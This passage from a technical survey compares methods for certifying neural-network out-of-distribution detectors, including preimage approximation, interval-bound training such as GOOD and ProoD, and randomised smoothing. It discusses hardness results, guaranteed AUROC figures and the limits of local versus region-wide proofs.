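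PREMAP's advantage over INVPROP depends on the problem. On the parking task, INVPROP was faster and gave a tighter outer bound. Zhang and colleagues report that PREMAP was faster and more precise on all three control tasks, but their figures show that INVPROP was more precise on one of them, balancing a pole on a cart. There INVPROP reached an over-approximation ratio of 1.12 in 225 seconds, while PREMAP reached 1.24 in six. PREMAP was set to stop at 1.25, so it might have reached a lower ratio if it had kept running. On the hardest task, INVPROP still had a ratio of 1.88 after six minutes, while PREMAP reached 1.23 in nine seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's choice of cuts with INVPROP's tightening of the hidden limits.

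### The two-cluster detector again

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund and colleagues ran their method, PREMAP2, on the two-cluster detector of Kotha and colleagues. On an ordinary processor, it produced an under-approximation with a ratio of 0.9 in 6.9 seconds and an over-approximation with a ratio of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds. INVPROP took 12 seconds on a graphics processor to reach a ratio of 1.14. The hardware and stopping rules differ, so the times are only roughly comparable, but either method is fast enough for a network this small.

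The larger gain is the inner bound. INVPROP divides the square into certified outliers, which lie outside the over-approximation, and probable non-outliers. PREMAP2 divides it into three groups:

- **Certified outliers** lie outside the over-approximation, and the detector provably rejects all of them.
- **Certified non-outliers** lie inside the under-approximation, and the detector provably accepts all of them.
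- **Undecided inputs** lie between the two bounds.

If the high-confidence set has an area of 1, the undecided group has an area of about 0.2, half of it inside the set and half outside. These inputs are undecided only in the proof, and running the network on any one of them shows whether it is in the set. The certificates therefore add nothing for a single known input. They are useful for regions, which contain too many points to run the network on each one.

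"Certified" likewise refers to how the network classifies an input, not where the input came from. The clusters come from normal distributions, which have no boundary, so a genuine sample occasionally falls far enough from its cluster's centre to be among the certified outliers. If the network had wrongly learned to accept an empty corner of the square, PREMAP2 would have correctly certified that corner as non-outliers.

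The certificate may not imply much confidence either. Björklund and colleagues describe the verdict as a comparison between the OOD logit and the logits of the real classes, which suggests a threshold of 0 on the logit gap. A certified non-outlier could then have an ID confidence of only 0.5.

With both bounds, one could test both claims. For claim B, one would minimise the linear lower bound on each piece of the domain over the part of the reference region in that piece. If none of these minimums is negative, the detector accepts the entire reference region. But Björklund and his co-authors, like Kotha and colleagues, did not specify a reference region, so their result describes the detector closely without proving either claim. A ratio of 0.9 does not settle claim B, because the missing tenth could lie near the centre of a cluster.

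### Splitting on hidden units

PREMAP can also split a piece by whether a chosen unstable hidden unit is on or off, which is called ReLU splitting. If t(x) is the unit's input, one part contains the network inputs x with t(x) ≥ 0 and the other contains those with t(x) < 0. The unit's output is exactly t(x) in the first part and 0 in the second, so neither part needs a relaxation for this unit.

In the one-dimensional detector, the first-layer units switch at x = 0, between the clusters. The second-layer units switch where |x| = 1, at the centres of both clusters, so splitting on one of them cuts the domain in two places. Splitting on one unit from each layer leaves four pieces, and on each piece the network is linear and both approximations are exact. Splitting where the units switch therefore gives the same cuts that one would have chosen by hand.

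Splitting on a ReLU stabilises that unit completely, however many inputs feed into it, so the advantage over cutting single pixels grows with the number of inputs. ReLU splitting is also guaranteed to finish, because once PREMAP has split on every unstable unit, the network is linear in each piece and needs no relaxation. In the worst case, though, N unstable units lead to 2^N pieces, so for most networks this guarantee is theoretical.

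The pieces are harder to describe than boxes. The boundary between on and off is flat for a unit in the first layer, but it can bend for a deeper unit, and a polytope can then only approximate it. Zhang and colleagues write that any flat boundary between the lower and upper linear bounds on t(x) gives a valid split into disjoint polytopes. The polytopes are disjoint but not necessarily sound, because the bounds for the "on" half assume that the unit is on, and a flat boundary may include some inputs for which it is off. A safe over-approximation would let the two halves overlap slightly, so that no input falls between them, and a safe under-approximation would leave out the strip where the unit's state is uncertain. One could instead keep the exact condition t(x) ≥ 0 and check it by running the network, but then the pieces are no longer polytopes.

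Knowing from a split that one unit is off also restricts what the other units can do. PREMAP uses this information through a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split, much as INVPROP uses γ for the output constraint. One test used an MNIST network with six layers of 100 units and let every pixel change by up to 0.09. Without the multipliers, the under-approximation covered 17% of the preimage when PREMAP reached its limit, and with them it covered 75% in less time. For over-approximations, the best multipliers were almost always close to 0 and the results hardly changed, so the multipliers help with claim B but not with claim A.

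Speed also depends on which unit the method splits. PREMAP picks the unit that divides the random samples most evenly. Björklund and colleagues tested ten scoring rules in random combinations and found that PREMAP's rule tended to slow the process down. The best rules scored units by how much error their relaxation adds to the final bound, so PREMAP2 uses a weighted sum of four of these. It also draws new samples when a piece has too few left. On the hardest control task, with ReLU splitting in both versions, PREMAP2 computed an over-approximation in 2.1 seconds, compared with 221 for PREMAP.

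### How far this reaches on images

The traffic-sign tests by Björklund and colleagues show how PREMAP2 performs on larger networks. Only a small patch of each image could vary, and the preimage was the set of patches for which the network still predicted the correct class. A run counted as complete if it reached a ratio of 0.9 from inside, or 1.1 from outside, within ten minutes. The completion rates below cover all cases, including those that every tool finished without splitting.

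| Method | Inside, fully connected | Inside, convolutional | Outside, fully connected | Outside, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% | 94% | 94% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% | 86% | 89% |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 13% | 85% | 89% |

In a fully connected network, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which requires fewer weights but often more units. The first layer of the convolutional network tested here has 28,800 units. PREMAP2 completed 70% of the under-approximations on this network, twice PREMAP's share, which is a substantial advance. ProbSpec, which splits only on inputs, completed 13%.

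These figures are weaker evidence about detectors than they seem, because most of each image was fixed, the task was classification, and the networks had no OOD logit.

Over-approximations have high completion rates because most patches do not change the predicted class. The preimage is therefore nearly the whole domain, and the domain itself is often within a ratio of 1.1 before any work begins. By contrast, a good detector over the space of all images would accept so small a share of them that PREMAP2's random samples, normally 2,000, would almost certainly all fall outside the accepted set. PREMAP2 could then neither estimate the ratio nor determine which pieces an under-approximation should start from. Users can give some inputs more weight, such as those near the training data, but PREMAP2 still draws the samples uniformly before weighting them, so a weight concentrated on a tiny region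 would require a very large number of samples.

### What the hardness result rules out

Better engineering can extend this reach, but exact answers have a theoretical limit. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs on which a network violates a property is #P-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network, with one violating input for each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count the solutions of any formula, which no known method can do quickly.

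The theorem is about counting inputs, but a short argument extends it to volume. Suppose the formula has n variables and each network input ranges from 0 to 1. Two ReLUs per input can round it to 0 or 1 everywhere except in a narrow strip around 0.5. Each assignment then corresponds to a cube of volume 2^−n, and the preimage consists of the cubes whose assignments satisfy the formula, apart from a small error due to the strips. If the strips are narrow enough, dividing the exact volume by 2^−n and rounding gives the number of satisfying assignments. Computing the exact volume of a preimage is therefore #P-hard.

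The #P-hardness result describes the worst case, and trained detectors may be easier to analyze than networks built from logical formulas. It also concerns exact volumes. For any network, a million random samples are enough to estimate the share of the domain that a detector accepts to within about a tenth of a percentage point. More importantly, checking claim A only requires determining whether any confident input lies outside the reference region, which is the kind of yes-or-no question that ordinary verifiers are built to answer. Such questions are NP-complete in general, but verifiers often answer them in practice. The #P-hardness result therefore limits complete descriptions of the high-confidence set more directly than it limits proofs about detectors.

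### Giving up some certainty

Marzari and colleagues instead conclude from the hardness result that one should accept a small, controlled error. Their method, RF-ProVe, published in November 2025, labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains many shallow decision trees on these labels. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that contain only inputs with the desired output.

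A box might pass this stage by luck, so RF-ProVe draws n fresh inputs from it and discards the box if a single one fails. Suppose that less than a share R of the box has the desired output. The chance that all n inputs pass is then below R^n. Setting this equal to a permitted risk δ gives

n = ln δ / ln R.

With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379. A box with more than 0.5% exceptions then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The calculation does not depend on the network, its size or the number of inputs.

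This guarantee holds only for each box separately, so if all 1,024 candidate boxes were bad, about one could still pass. Doubling n to 2,761 would reduce the risk of any bad box passing to one in a thousand. The formula also does not strictly apply to boxes that already contain n training samples. They skip the test, but the tree selected them because those same samples had the desired output.

The guarantee on coverage is weaker still. It assumes that the true preimage is a union of boxes that are not too thin, and the number of training samples it requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At the tree depth used in the experiments, it requires more than 44,000 samples for one input and 45 million for three. The experiments used 20,000, so the reported coverage is an estimate that the theorem does not guarantee.

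RF-ProVe's experimental results are still impressive. On the hardest control task, it covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, with an estimated 0.3% of exceptions. PREMAP covered 79% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. Marzari and his co-authors did not compare RF-ProVe with PREMAP2 or test it on images, which they consider less meaningful for safety analysis.

For a detector, how much the exceptions matter depends on the claim. If RF-ProVe certified a reference region around the data, up to 0.5% of its volume might get low confidence, which would cause some false alarms that many users could tolerate. For claim A, one would run RF-ProVe on the rejected inputs instead, and up to 0.5% of the volume that it labels "rejected" might get high confidence. Even this small share matters, because a deliberate search can find confident mistakes even where random samples show none,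 as it did with the noise images of Hein and colleagues.

### Detectors with realistic inputs

None of the works cited so far reports a region-wide proof for a detector with realistic inputs. Kotha et al. and Björklund et al. demonstrate detection only on the two-cluster network, and their larger experiments are on controllers and classifiers.

General verification tools have developed in other directions. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolbox that covers video, graphs, medical images and malware. Its list of supported properties includes robustness, fairness and tolerance to errors in the weights, but not out-of-distribution detection. For networks too large to analyze exactly, it offers a sampling-based mode that gives probabilistic guarantees.

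A detector that monitors a few sensor readings looks like the most feasible one to verify next. PREMAP2 took about two seconds to enclose a preimage of a controller with 512 hidden units, which is more units than the two-cluster detector has, but it did so only over a restricted range of states. For photographs, there is still no reference region and no proof.

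## Guarantees around single images and far from the data

For photographs, researchers have proved low confidence over small neighbourhoods instead of the whole input space. Such a local guarantee takes a known outlier z and a radius ε, and gives an upper bound on the confidence for every valid image whose pixel values are all within ε of those of z. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the neighbourhood is a small cube around z, cut off where it would leave that range. Proving the bound is a forward problem, the same one that a cell-by-cell proof of claim A solves for each cell.

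Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, gave such guarantees for photographs, whereas earlier ones had been meaningful only around noise. One example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 network provably gives every class a probability below 22.7% on all images whose pixel values are each within 0.01 of the photograph's, a change people can hardly see. A network trained with outlier exposure was also unsure about the original photograph, but a search of the same set of images found one on which it was overconfident.

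These networks have no OOD logit, so "confidence" here means the largest softmax probability, which is never below 1/K with K classes (10% for CIFAR-10).

### From pixel intervals to a limit on confidence

Bitterwolf and his co-authors call their method GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. It uses interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every value forward through the network. If l and u are the limits on a layer's inputs, the limits on its weighted sums are

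lower: [W]₊l − [W]₋u + b, upper: [W]₊u − [W]₋l + b,

where [W]₊ contains the positive weights and [W]₋ the sizes of the negative ones. Take a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value is 2·0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 and its smallest is 2·0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits on its output.

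The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, but the intervals tend to widen with depth because interval arithmetic treats the values in a layer as independent.

GOOD recovers some precision at the last layer by subtracting the weights of two logits before bounding their difference. Suppose the logits equal 2h and h, where h lies between 0 and 1. Bounding them separately shows only that the first is at most 2 and the second at least 0, which limits their difference to at most 2. If we subtract the weights first, the difference is h, which is at most 1. GOOD does this for every pair of classes and obtains an upper limit D_kl on how far logit k can exceed logit l anywhere in the cube.

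These limits lead directly to a limit on confidence. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_k) gives

P(class k) = 1 / Σ exp(z_l − z_k) ≤ 1 / Σ exp(−D_kl),

where the sums run over all classes l, and the term for l = k is 1. The largest of these bounds over all k limits the confidence. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9/e), or about 23%. If the differences can reach 3, the limit is 69%, and if they can reach 5, it is 94%.

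For networks trained in the usual way, the intervals are so wide that the limit is useless. GOOD therefore trains the network to make the intervals narrow. The training loss has the usual term for labelled images and a second term for outliers, which grows with a, the largest D_kl. Early in training, a can be several orders of magnitude larger than the usual term, so Bitterwolf and colleagues use log(a²/2 + 1) instead of a. They also gradually increase the radius and the weight of the outlier term. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, and most of the 50 million images they used appeared only once during training.

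### How much separation GOOD guarantees

The 23% limit applies to one chimpanzee image. To measure how well the detector works overall, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute a guaranteed AUROC. They calculate it like an ordinary AUROC, using the actual confidence for each ID image, but for each outlier they use the proved upper limit on confidence over its cube. No attacker who stays within the cubes can push the AUROC on those test images below this value.

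The subscripts below give the percentage of training outliers to which GOOD applied the worst-case loss.

| Training data | Radius | Version | Accuracy | Outliers | AUROC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | GOOD₁₀₀ | 98.7% | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | GOOD₁₀₀ | 98.7% | Letters | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | GOOD₁₀₀ | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
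| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.542 |

The best results are for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 other classes, don't look much like house numbers, and the guarantee is nearly as good as the performance on unaltered images. The detector also did very well on handwritten letters, although its training data included none. Its mean confidence was 27% on letters and 98% on digits, compared with 88% on letters for a network trained with outlier exposure. But the guarantee for letters is almost worthless, because it only ensures an AUROC of at least 0.033. The strongest attack lowered the AUROC to 0.538, so the true worst case lies between those two values.

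For CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ is better in the worst case than the network trained with outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers, it guarantees a modest AUROC of 0.423. An attack lowered the other network's AUROC to 0.110, and a stronger attack could only lower it further. The attack used only 1,000 of the outliers, so the comparison is subject to a small sampling error.

Accuracy was barely lower than that of a normally trained network of the same design, which is unusual for certified networks. When earlier researchers used interval bounds to certify the predicted class around ID images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 71.2%, at a slightly smaller radius. GOOD does not apply such bounds around ID images, so a small change to one may still cause a false alarm, and its guarantees support claim A but not claim B.

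### The trade-off in the quantile version

GOOD₁₀₀ guarantees more than GOOD₈₀ on CIFAR-10, but it is worse at separating unaltered in-distribution and out-of-distribution images than a normally trained network, which reaches 0.843. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the training outliers, which still included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after they had removed the known duplicates. Training a network to be provably unsure about dogs in the outliers also lowers its confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10, because it cannot be confident about one set and provably unsure about the other.

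The quantile version avoids part of this conflict. It ranks the 128 outliers in each batch by their worst-case loss. GOOD₈₀ applies that loss to the 102 images with the lowest values and, for the other 26, trains for low confidence only on the unaltered image. Those 26 are the hardest for the network to separate from genuine images, and many of them may not be outliers.

The percentage in the subscript controls the balance between AUROC on unaltered images and guaranteed AUROC. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, GOOD₂₀ had an unaltered AUROC of 0.903 and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.118. Moving to GOOD₈₀ lowered the unaltered AUROC by 0.047 and raised the guaranteed AUROC by 0.305. Going from there to GOOD₁₀₀ lowered the unaltered AUROC by another 0.156 and raised the guaranteed AUROC by only 0.119. On SVHN, where few training outliers resemble house numbers, full worst-case training reduced the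 unaltered AUROC very little.

### Why attacks are not enough

Before GOOD, Hein and colleagues proposed ACET, a defence without guarantees. At each training step, ACET searches near an outlier for the image with the highest confidence and trains the network to give that image low confidence. On CIFAR-10, the mean confidence on altered noise was 0.112, compared with 1.000 for a normally trained network. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, ACET's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 0.745 under attack, well above any AUROC GOOD could guarantee.

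Such a figure is reliable only if the attack is strong. Most attacks follow the gradient of the confidence, but a network trained to be unsure around outliers may have constant confidence there. The gradient is then zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even if an image elsewhere in the cube gets high confidence. Attackers avoid this by starting from several points, such as random images in the cube or a version of the outlier with less contrast, and by reusing images that fooled another network.

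Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, used a wider set of attacks and found ACET and a similar defence, ATOM, much less robust than published results had suggested. Unlike a proved limit, such results depend on how well the attacks search for failures. The researchers retrained both defences on a different collection of outliers, and AUROC on CIFAR-100 images under attack was then 0.040 for ACET and 0.217 for ATOM. The new training data and network design may explain part of the fall, and the researchers note that both training procedures give inconsistent results.

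### ProoD: a small certified network beside a large ordinary one

Interval bounds restrict GOOD to fairly shallow networks, because the intervals become too wide in deep ones. Meinke and colleagues therefore split the work between two networks. In their system, ProoD, an ordinary deep classifier estimates which class an image belongs to, and a small network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(x) that the image is in-distribution. The final probability of class y is

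P(y | x) = q(x)·P_c(y | x) + (1 − q(x))/K,

where P_c is the classifier's softmax output. If the discriminator is sure that an image is foreign, q is close to 0 and every class gets about 1/K, whatever the classifier's output.

Since P_c is at most 1, the confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·q(x). An upper bound on q over a cube is therefore enough to limit the confidence there, whatever the classifier's size or type. With ten classes and q at most 0.1 throughout the cube, the confidence is at most 0.19. This method needs one upper bound, on a single output, whereas GOOD needs one for each ordered pair of classes, or 90 for ten classes and almost a million for 1,000.

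Meinke and colleagues first train the discriminator, using interval bounds around the outliers. They then freeze it and train the classifier with outlier exposure applied to the combined output. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator alone had an AUROC of only 0.726 against SVHN images, but the combined system reached 0.983 because the classifier already assigns low confidence to most unaltered outliers. When an attacker makes the classifier overconfident, the discriminator still limits the combined confidence.

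The discriminator's training treats genuine images and worst-case outliers as equally common, which makes q low even for many genuine images. Meinke and colleagues compensate by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit, which multiplies the odds of being in-distribution by exp(Δ). This adjustment weakens the guarantee. They chose Δ = 3 for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the odds by about 20, so an upper limit of 0.1 on q becomes 0.69, and the limit on the confidence rises from 0.19 to 0.72.

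The comparison below uses networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD on the same outliers as ProoD, so GOOD's figures differ from those in the original work.

| | GOOD₈₀, retrained | ProoD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.4% | 95.0% |
| AUROC, SVHN | 0.908 | 0.983 |
| Guaranteed AUROC, SVHN | 0.434 | 0.533 |
| AUROC, smooth noise | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Guaranteed AUROC, smooth noise | 0.729 | 0.382 |

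ProoD is clearly better on accuracy and unaltered outliers, but neither system has the better guarantee on every kind of outlier. ProoD also works on tasks where GOOD does not. With 100 classes, GOOD's training failed and its accuracy was below 25%, while ProoD's was 77.2%. However, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-10 images was only 0.173. On larger photographs of nine types of animals, its guaranteed AUROC was 0.674 against aircraft and 0.575 against flowers. Meinke and colleagues believe these were the first worst-case guarantees for OOD detection on high-resolution images.

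The bounds are tight. In every test, the attacks brought ProoD's AUROC to within 0.014 of the guaranteed value, so a stronger verifier could improve the guarantee very little. Training seems to matter more than the verifier. Meinke and colleagues cite an attempt to use much more powerful techniques to certify ACET networks, which were not trained for verification. The resulting guarantees were significantly weaker than GOOD's.

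The guarantees look worse at a fixed threshold, which any deployed detector needs. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) tested published CIFAR-10 networks at the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images. ProoD accepted 5.5% of unaltered outliers on average. Under attack it accepted 86%, and its certificate did not rule out 100%. The original GOOD₈₀ accepted 30% of unaltered outliers and provably no more than 72% of altered ones, on an average that includes pure noise. A detector can therefore have a guaranteed AUROC of 0.5 but no useful guarantee at the threshold used in practice. A limit of 0.72 on an outlier's confidence does not help if the threshold has to be lower than that to accept genuine images.

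### Why confidence rises far from the data

Local guarantees cover only inputs near chosen images. A different type concerns inputs very far from the data, where Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU networks fail.

The proof follows a ray from the origin, the points βx for a fixed direction x and growing β. The network is linear (up to a constant) on each of finitely many polytopes. These are convex, so once the ray has left one, it can't return. It can therefore change polytopes only a finite number of times, and beyond some distance it stays in the same one for ever. From there on, the logit of each class k has the form

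z_k = s_k·β + a_k,

with a fixed slope s_k and offset a_k. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, one logit pulls away from all others and its softmax probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues show that ties are rare: if no two classes have identical weights in any of the polytopes, the result holds for almost every direction.

Suppose the logits for two classes are 0.5β and 0.4β + 2. At β = 1, the second class has a probability of 0.87. The classes are equally likely at β = 20, and at β = 100 the first has a probability of 0.9997. That confidence comes from a small difference in slopes, in a region where the network has never seen data. Dividing all logits by a constant only delays the rise in confidence.

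Hein and colleagues checked this by multiplying noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 for a normally trained network and 45.3 for one trained with ACET, so training near the data also affects the network further out but doesn't remove the problem. On MNIST, ACET raised the factor from 1.5 to 3·10¹⁵.

These scaled images are invalid because their pixel values exceed 1. The theorem therefore does not prove that confident mistakes exist in a domain with fixed limits, but it applies directly to a sensor whose readings have no natural upper limit. The same mechanism can still cause overconfidence within fixed limits. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, the normal CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images, while the ACET network was that confident on 3.4%.

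### What an OOD logit has to do far away

Adding an OOD logit does not avoid the theorem, since it only adds one more class that may have the largest logit. If the OOD logit has a larger slope than every real class along the last stretch of a ray, the ID confidence tends to 0, as it should. If any real class has a larger slope than the OOD logit, the ID confidence tends to 1. If the OOD logit ties with the steepest real class, the ID confidence tends to a value in between that depends on the offsets.

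The OOD logit must therefore grow faster than every real logit in every direction. The one-dimensional detector from earlier meets this condition because its logit gap is 3 − 2|x| beyond the two clusters, which falls without limit on both sides. A single linear function could not do this, since falling in one direction means rising in the opposite one. Ordinary training on outliers does not enforce the condition. Kotha and colleagues drew their outliers from a square, which leaves the slopes outside it unconstrained. Rashid and colleagues instead design the logit of their extra class to grow faster than the real logits away from the training data.

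Some models avoid the problem through their form. Hein and colleagues consider radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ·‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training point x_l. All these terms vanish far from the data, so the logits become equal. Let A be the largest total difference in weights between any two classes. The confidence is then at most 1/K + η at every input whose distance r from the nearest training point satisfies

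r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(A / log(1 + Kη)).

With ten classes, A = 100, γ = 1 and η = 0.1, the confidence is at most 20% for any input more than 2.23 from every training point. This proves claim A over an unbounded domain, with a union of balls as the reference region, and needs no verifier. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

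### Densities and negative weights

Meinke and Hein offered one answer in 2020: CCU, a density-based model. As Meinke and colleagues describe it, CCU attaches two Gaussian mixture density estimates to the softmax layer, one for in-distribution data and one for outliers. Bayes' rule turns these densities into a probability q(x) that x is in-distribution. Where q is small, the predicted probabilities of the K classes move towards 1/K.

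A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the ID density be normal with variance 1 and the outlier density normal with variance 4, both centred on 0 and equally likely beforehand. The ratio of the two densities is 2·exp(−3x²/8), so q is 0.67 at the centre but only 0.005 at x = 4. The ratio keeps shrinking as x grows, and the classifier's logits can't counteract this because softmax converts them to probabilities of at most 1.

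Gaussian mixtures are too crude to distinguish different kinds of photographs, so CCU's guarantee is of little use near the data. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a CCU network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.233 against adversarially perturbed CIFAR-100 images, and its certificates guaranteed nothing at the radius tested.

ProoD's guarantee far from the data comes from its discriminator. The last hidden layer uses ReLUs, so its outputs are never negative, and training forces all the weights after it to be negative. The discriminator's logit therefore cannot exceed its final offset. Far enough along any ray, each of these hidden outputs is either constant or grows linearly. If at least one grows, the logit falls without limit, q tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1/K. The guarantee fails only if all the hidden outputs stay constant along the ray, which Meinke and colleagues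 did not observe in any case they checked.

This guarantee is deterministic, but it holds only in the limit. Unlike the formula for radial basis functions, it doesn't give a distance beyond which confidence is low. Franco and colleagues also point out that low confidence at infinity doesn't necessarily make a detector better, because systems usually rescale their inputs to a fixed range.

### Rotations and changes in lighting

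A cube of radius 0.01 leaves out many ordinary changes, such as tilting the camera by a few degrees, which can alter some pixels by almost the full range from 0 to 1. *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses such changes with a framework called Vood. It treats the detector as a black box, so it can also handle detectors whose scores do not fit ordinary verification tools.

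Vood describes a change to an image by parameters such as the angle of rotation, instead of by thousands of pixel values. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change as the parameter changes. Suppose someone measures the score at every whole degree between −10° and 10°, and the score can change by at most 0.04 per degree. Every angle in this range is within half a degree of a measured one, so the score cannot exceed the highest measured value by more than 0.02 anywhere in the range. Vood uses an optimisation method built on this principle to search for the worst case.

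Zhang, Chen and their co-authors prove that most detection scores have a Lipschitz constant under natural transformations. Vood estimates this constant rather than computing it exactly, using extreme value theory (the statistics of the largest values in a sample), and adds a safety factor. If the true constant in the example were 0.2 instead of 0.04, the score could rise by 0.1 between measurements undetected. The final guarantee is therefore statistical and depends on the estimate being high enough. GOOD and ProoD make no such estimate, so their limits hold for every image in the cube, up to rounding errors.

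### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too deep for interval bounds. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and averages the network's outputs. Two nearby inputs produce heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much, whatever the network computes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the exact limit: *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states that if a class has a smoothed probability p at x, then within a Euclidean distance r its probability is at most

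Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.3 and σ = 0.12, the probability stays below 0.49 within a distance of 0.06.

That distance is small for an image. The corners of a cube of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR-10 image are 0.55 from its centre, because small changes to 3,072 values add up. At this distance the formula gives a limit of almost 1, so smoothing with this amount of noise cannot replace GOOD's guarantee. More noise would extend the range but also make the images harder to recognise.

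The formula is deterministic, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, explains that certificates use bounds on p that come from random samples and hold only with a stated level of confidence. Franco and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a failure probability of 0.001. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed detector, not to the original network deployed without averaging.

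Franco and colleagues used smoothing to certify detectors not trained for certification. For p above 0.5, their theorem limits the confidence to p + 0.80·Φ⁻¹(p) within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.6, this limit is 0.80, while the exact formula gives 0.69 at the same distance. Once p exceeds about 0.66, the theorem's limit is above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

More seriously, the theorem doesn't cover outliers with p of 0.5 or less, which is where a good detector should put nearly all of them. Franco and colleagues give these images a score of 0, which is not a valid upper limit because the largest of ten probabilities is always at least 0.1. They also replace the confidence of genuine images with an upper limit, which raises it. So the average "guaranteed" AUROC of 0.890 they report on CIFAR-10 is not a proved lower bound in GOOD's sense. The proof would support a better calculation.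 Its limit on the slope holds for every p, so the confidence at any distance r is at most p + 0.80·r/σ.

Their complete system, DISTRO, uses a diffusion model to remove noise from images before they reach ProoD's classifier, and it keeps ProoD's discriminator. It therefore inherits ProoD's deterministic guarantee, with an almost identical average of 0.595. Under attack, DISTRO's average AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.642 for ProoD. This gain is only empirical and may partly reflect weaker attacks, since the random noise in the diffusion step makes standard attacks much less effective, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge.

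ROSS, a smoothing-based detector that Stoica and colleagues presented in 2026, has no certificate. It computes an existing detection score on 25 noisy copies of an image and takes the median. If the median is high enough, it adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree closely, because scores for outliers tend to vary more under noise. On a CIFAR-10 network, an attack that raised the scores of outliers by changing each pixel by up to 8/255 reduced the AUROC of the largest softmax probability to 0.038. With ROSS applied to this score, the AUROC was 0.527.

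ROSS also loses some accuracy on unaltered images. With a noise level of 0.025, one version reached an AUROC of 0.912 without an attack but only 0.189 under the strong attack. Raising the noise to the default level of 0.1 lowered the first figure to 0.847 and raised the second to 0.543. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to ROSS, which were weaker than attacks on the underlying score. This is reassuring, but the history of ACET and ATOM is a reason for caution, and ROSS has neither a deterministic nor a probabilistic guarantee.

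### From neighbourhoods to regions

Local guarantees have been proved for real photographs, while region-wide guarantees for detectors have not, because a local guarantee requires proving much less. A cube of radius 0.01 has sides of 0.02, so covering the space of CIFAR-10 images would take 50^3072 cubes. Even together, the neighbourhoods of GOOD's 50 million training outliers fill a negligible part of that space. A second photograph of the same chimpanzee would normally lie outside the cube around the first, so it would need its own proof.

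A user can quickly compute GOOD's limit for any new image with a few passes through the network. But the guarantees that Bitterwolf, Meinke and their colleagues report for whole collections are averages over test images. In their tests, these guarantees carry over to kinds of outliers not used in training, which is encouraging, but the certificates don't prove that they will. A proof that covered a whole region would not need a list of outliers.

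ProoD's design might help combine the two approaches. With ten classes, the combined system can be 90% confident only if q is at least 8/9, so the discriminator's logit, including Δ, must be at least log 8 ≈ 2.08. An over-approximation of the inputs that meet this condition would therefore enclose the system's entire high-confidence set, however large the classifier is. None of the works cited here attempts this. The difficulties of high dimension would remain, because the discriminator still takes whole images, but a verifier would only have to analyse a five-layer network with a single output.

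## What can be guaranteed about a threshold statistically

Region-wide proofs take the detector's threshold as given. Kotha and colleagues, for example, ask which inputs have a logit gap of at least 0. Such a threshold might reject 1% of genuine inputs or 40%, and a proof about the network alone cannot determine which, because the answer depends on how often each input occurs. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from data and limits the false-alarm rate for any network.

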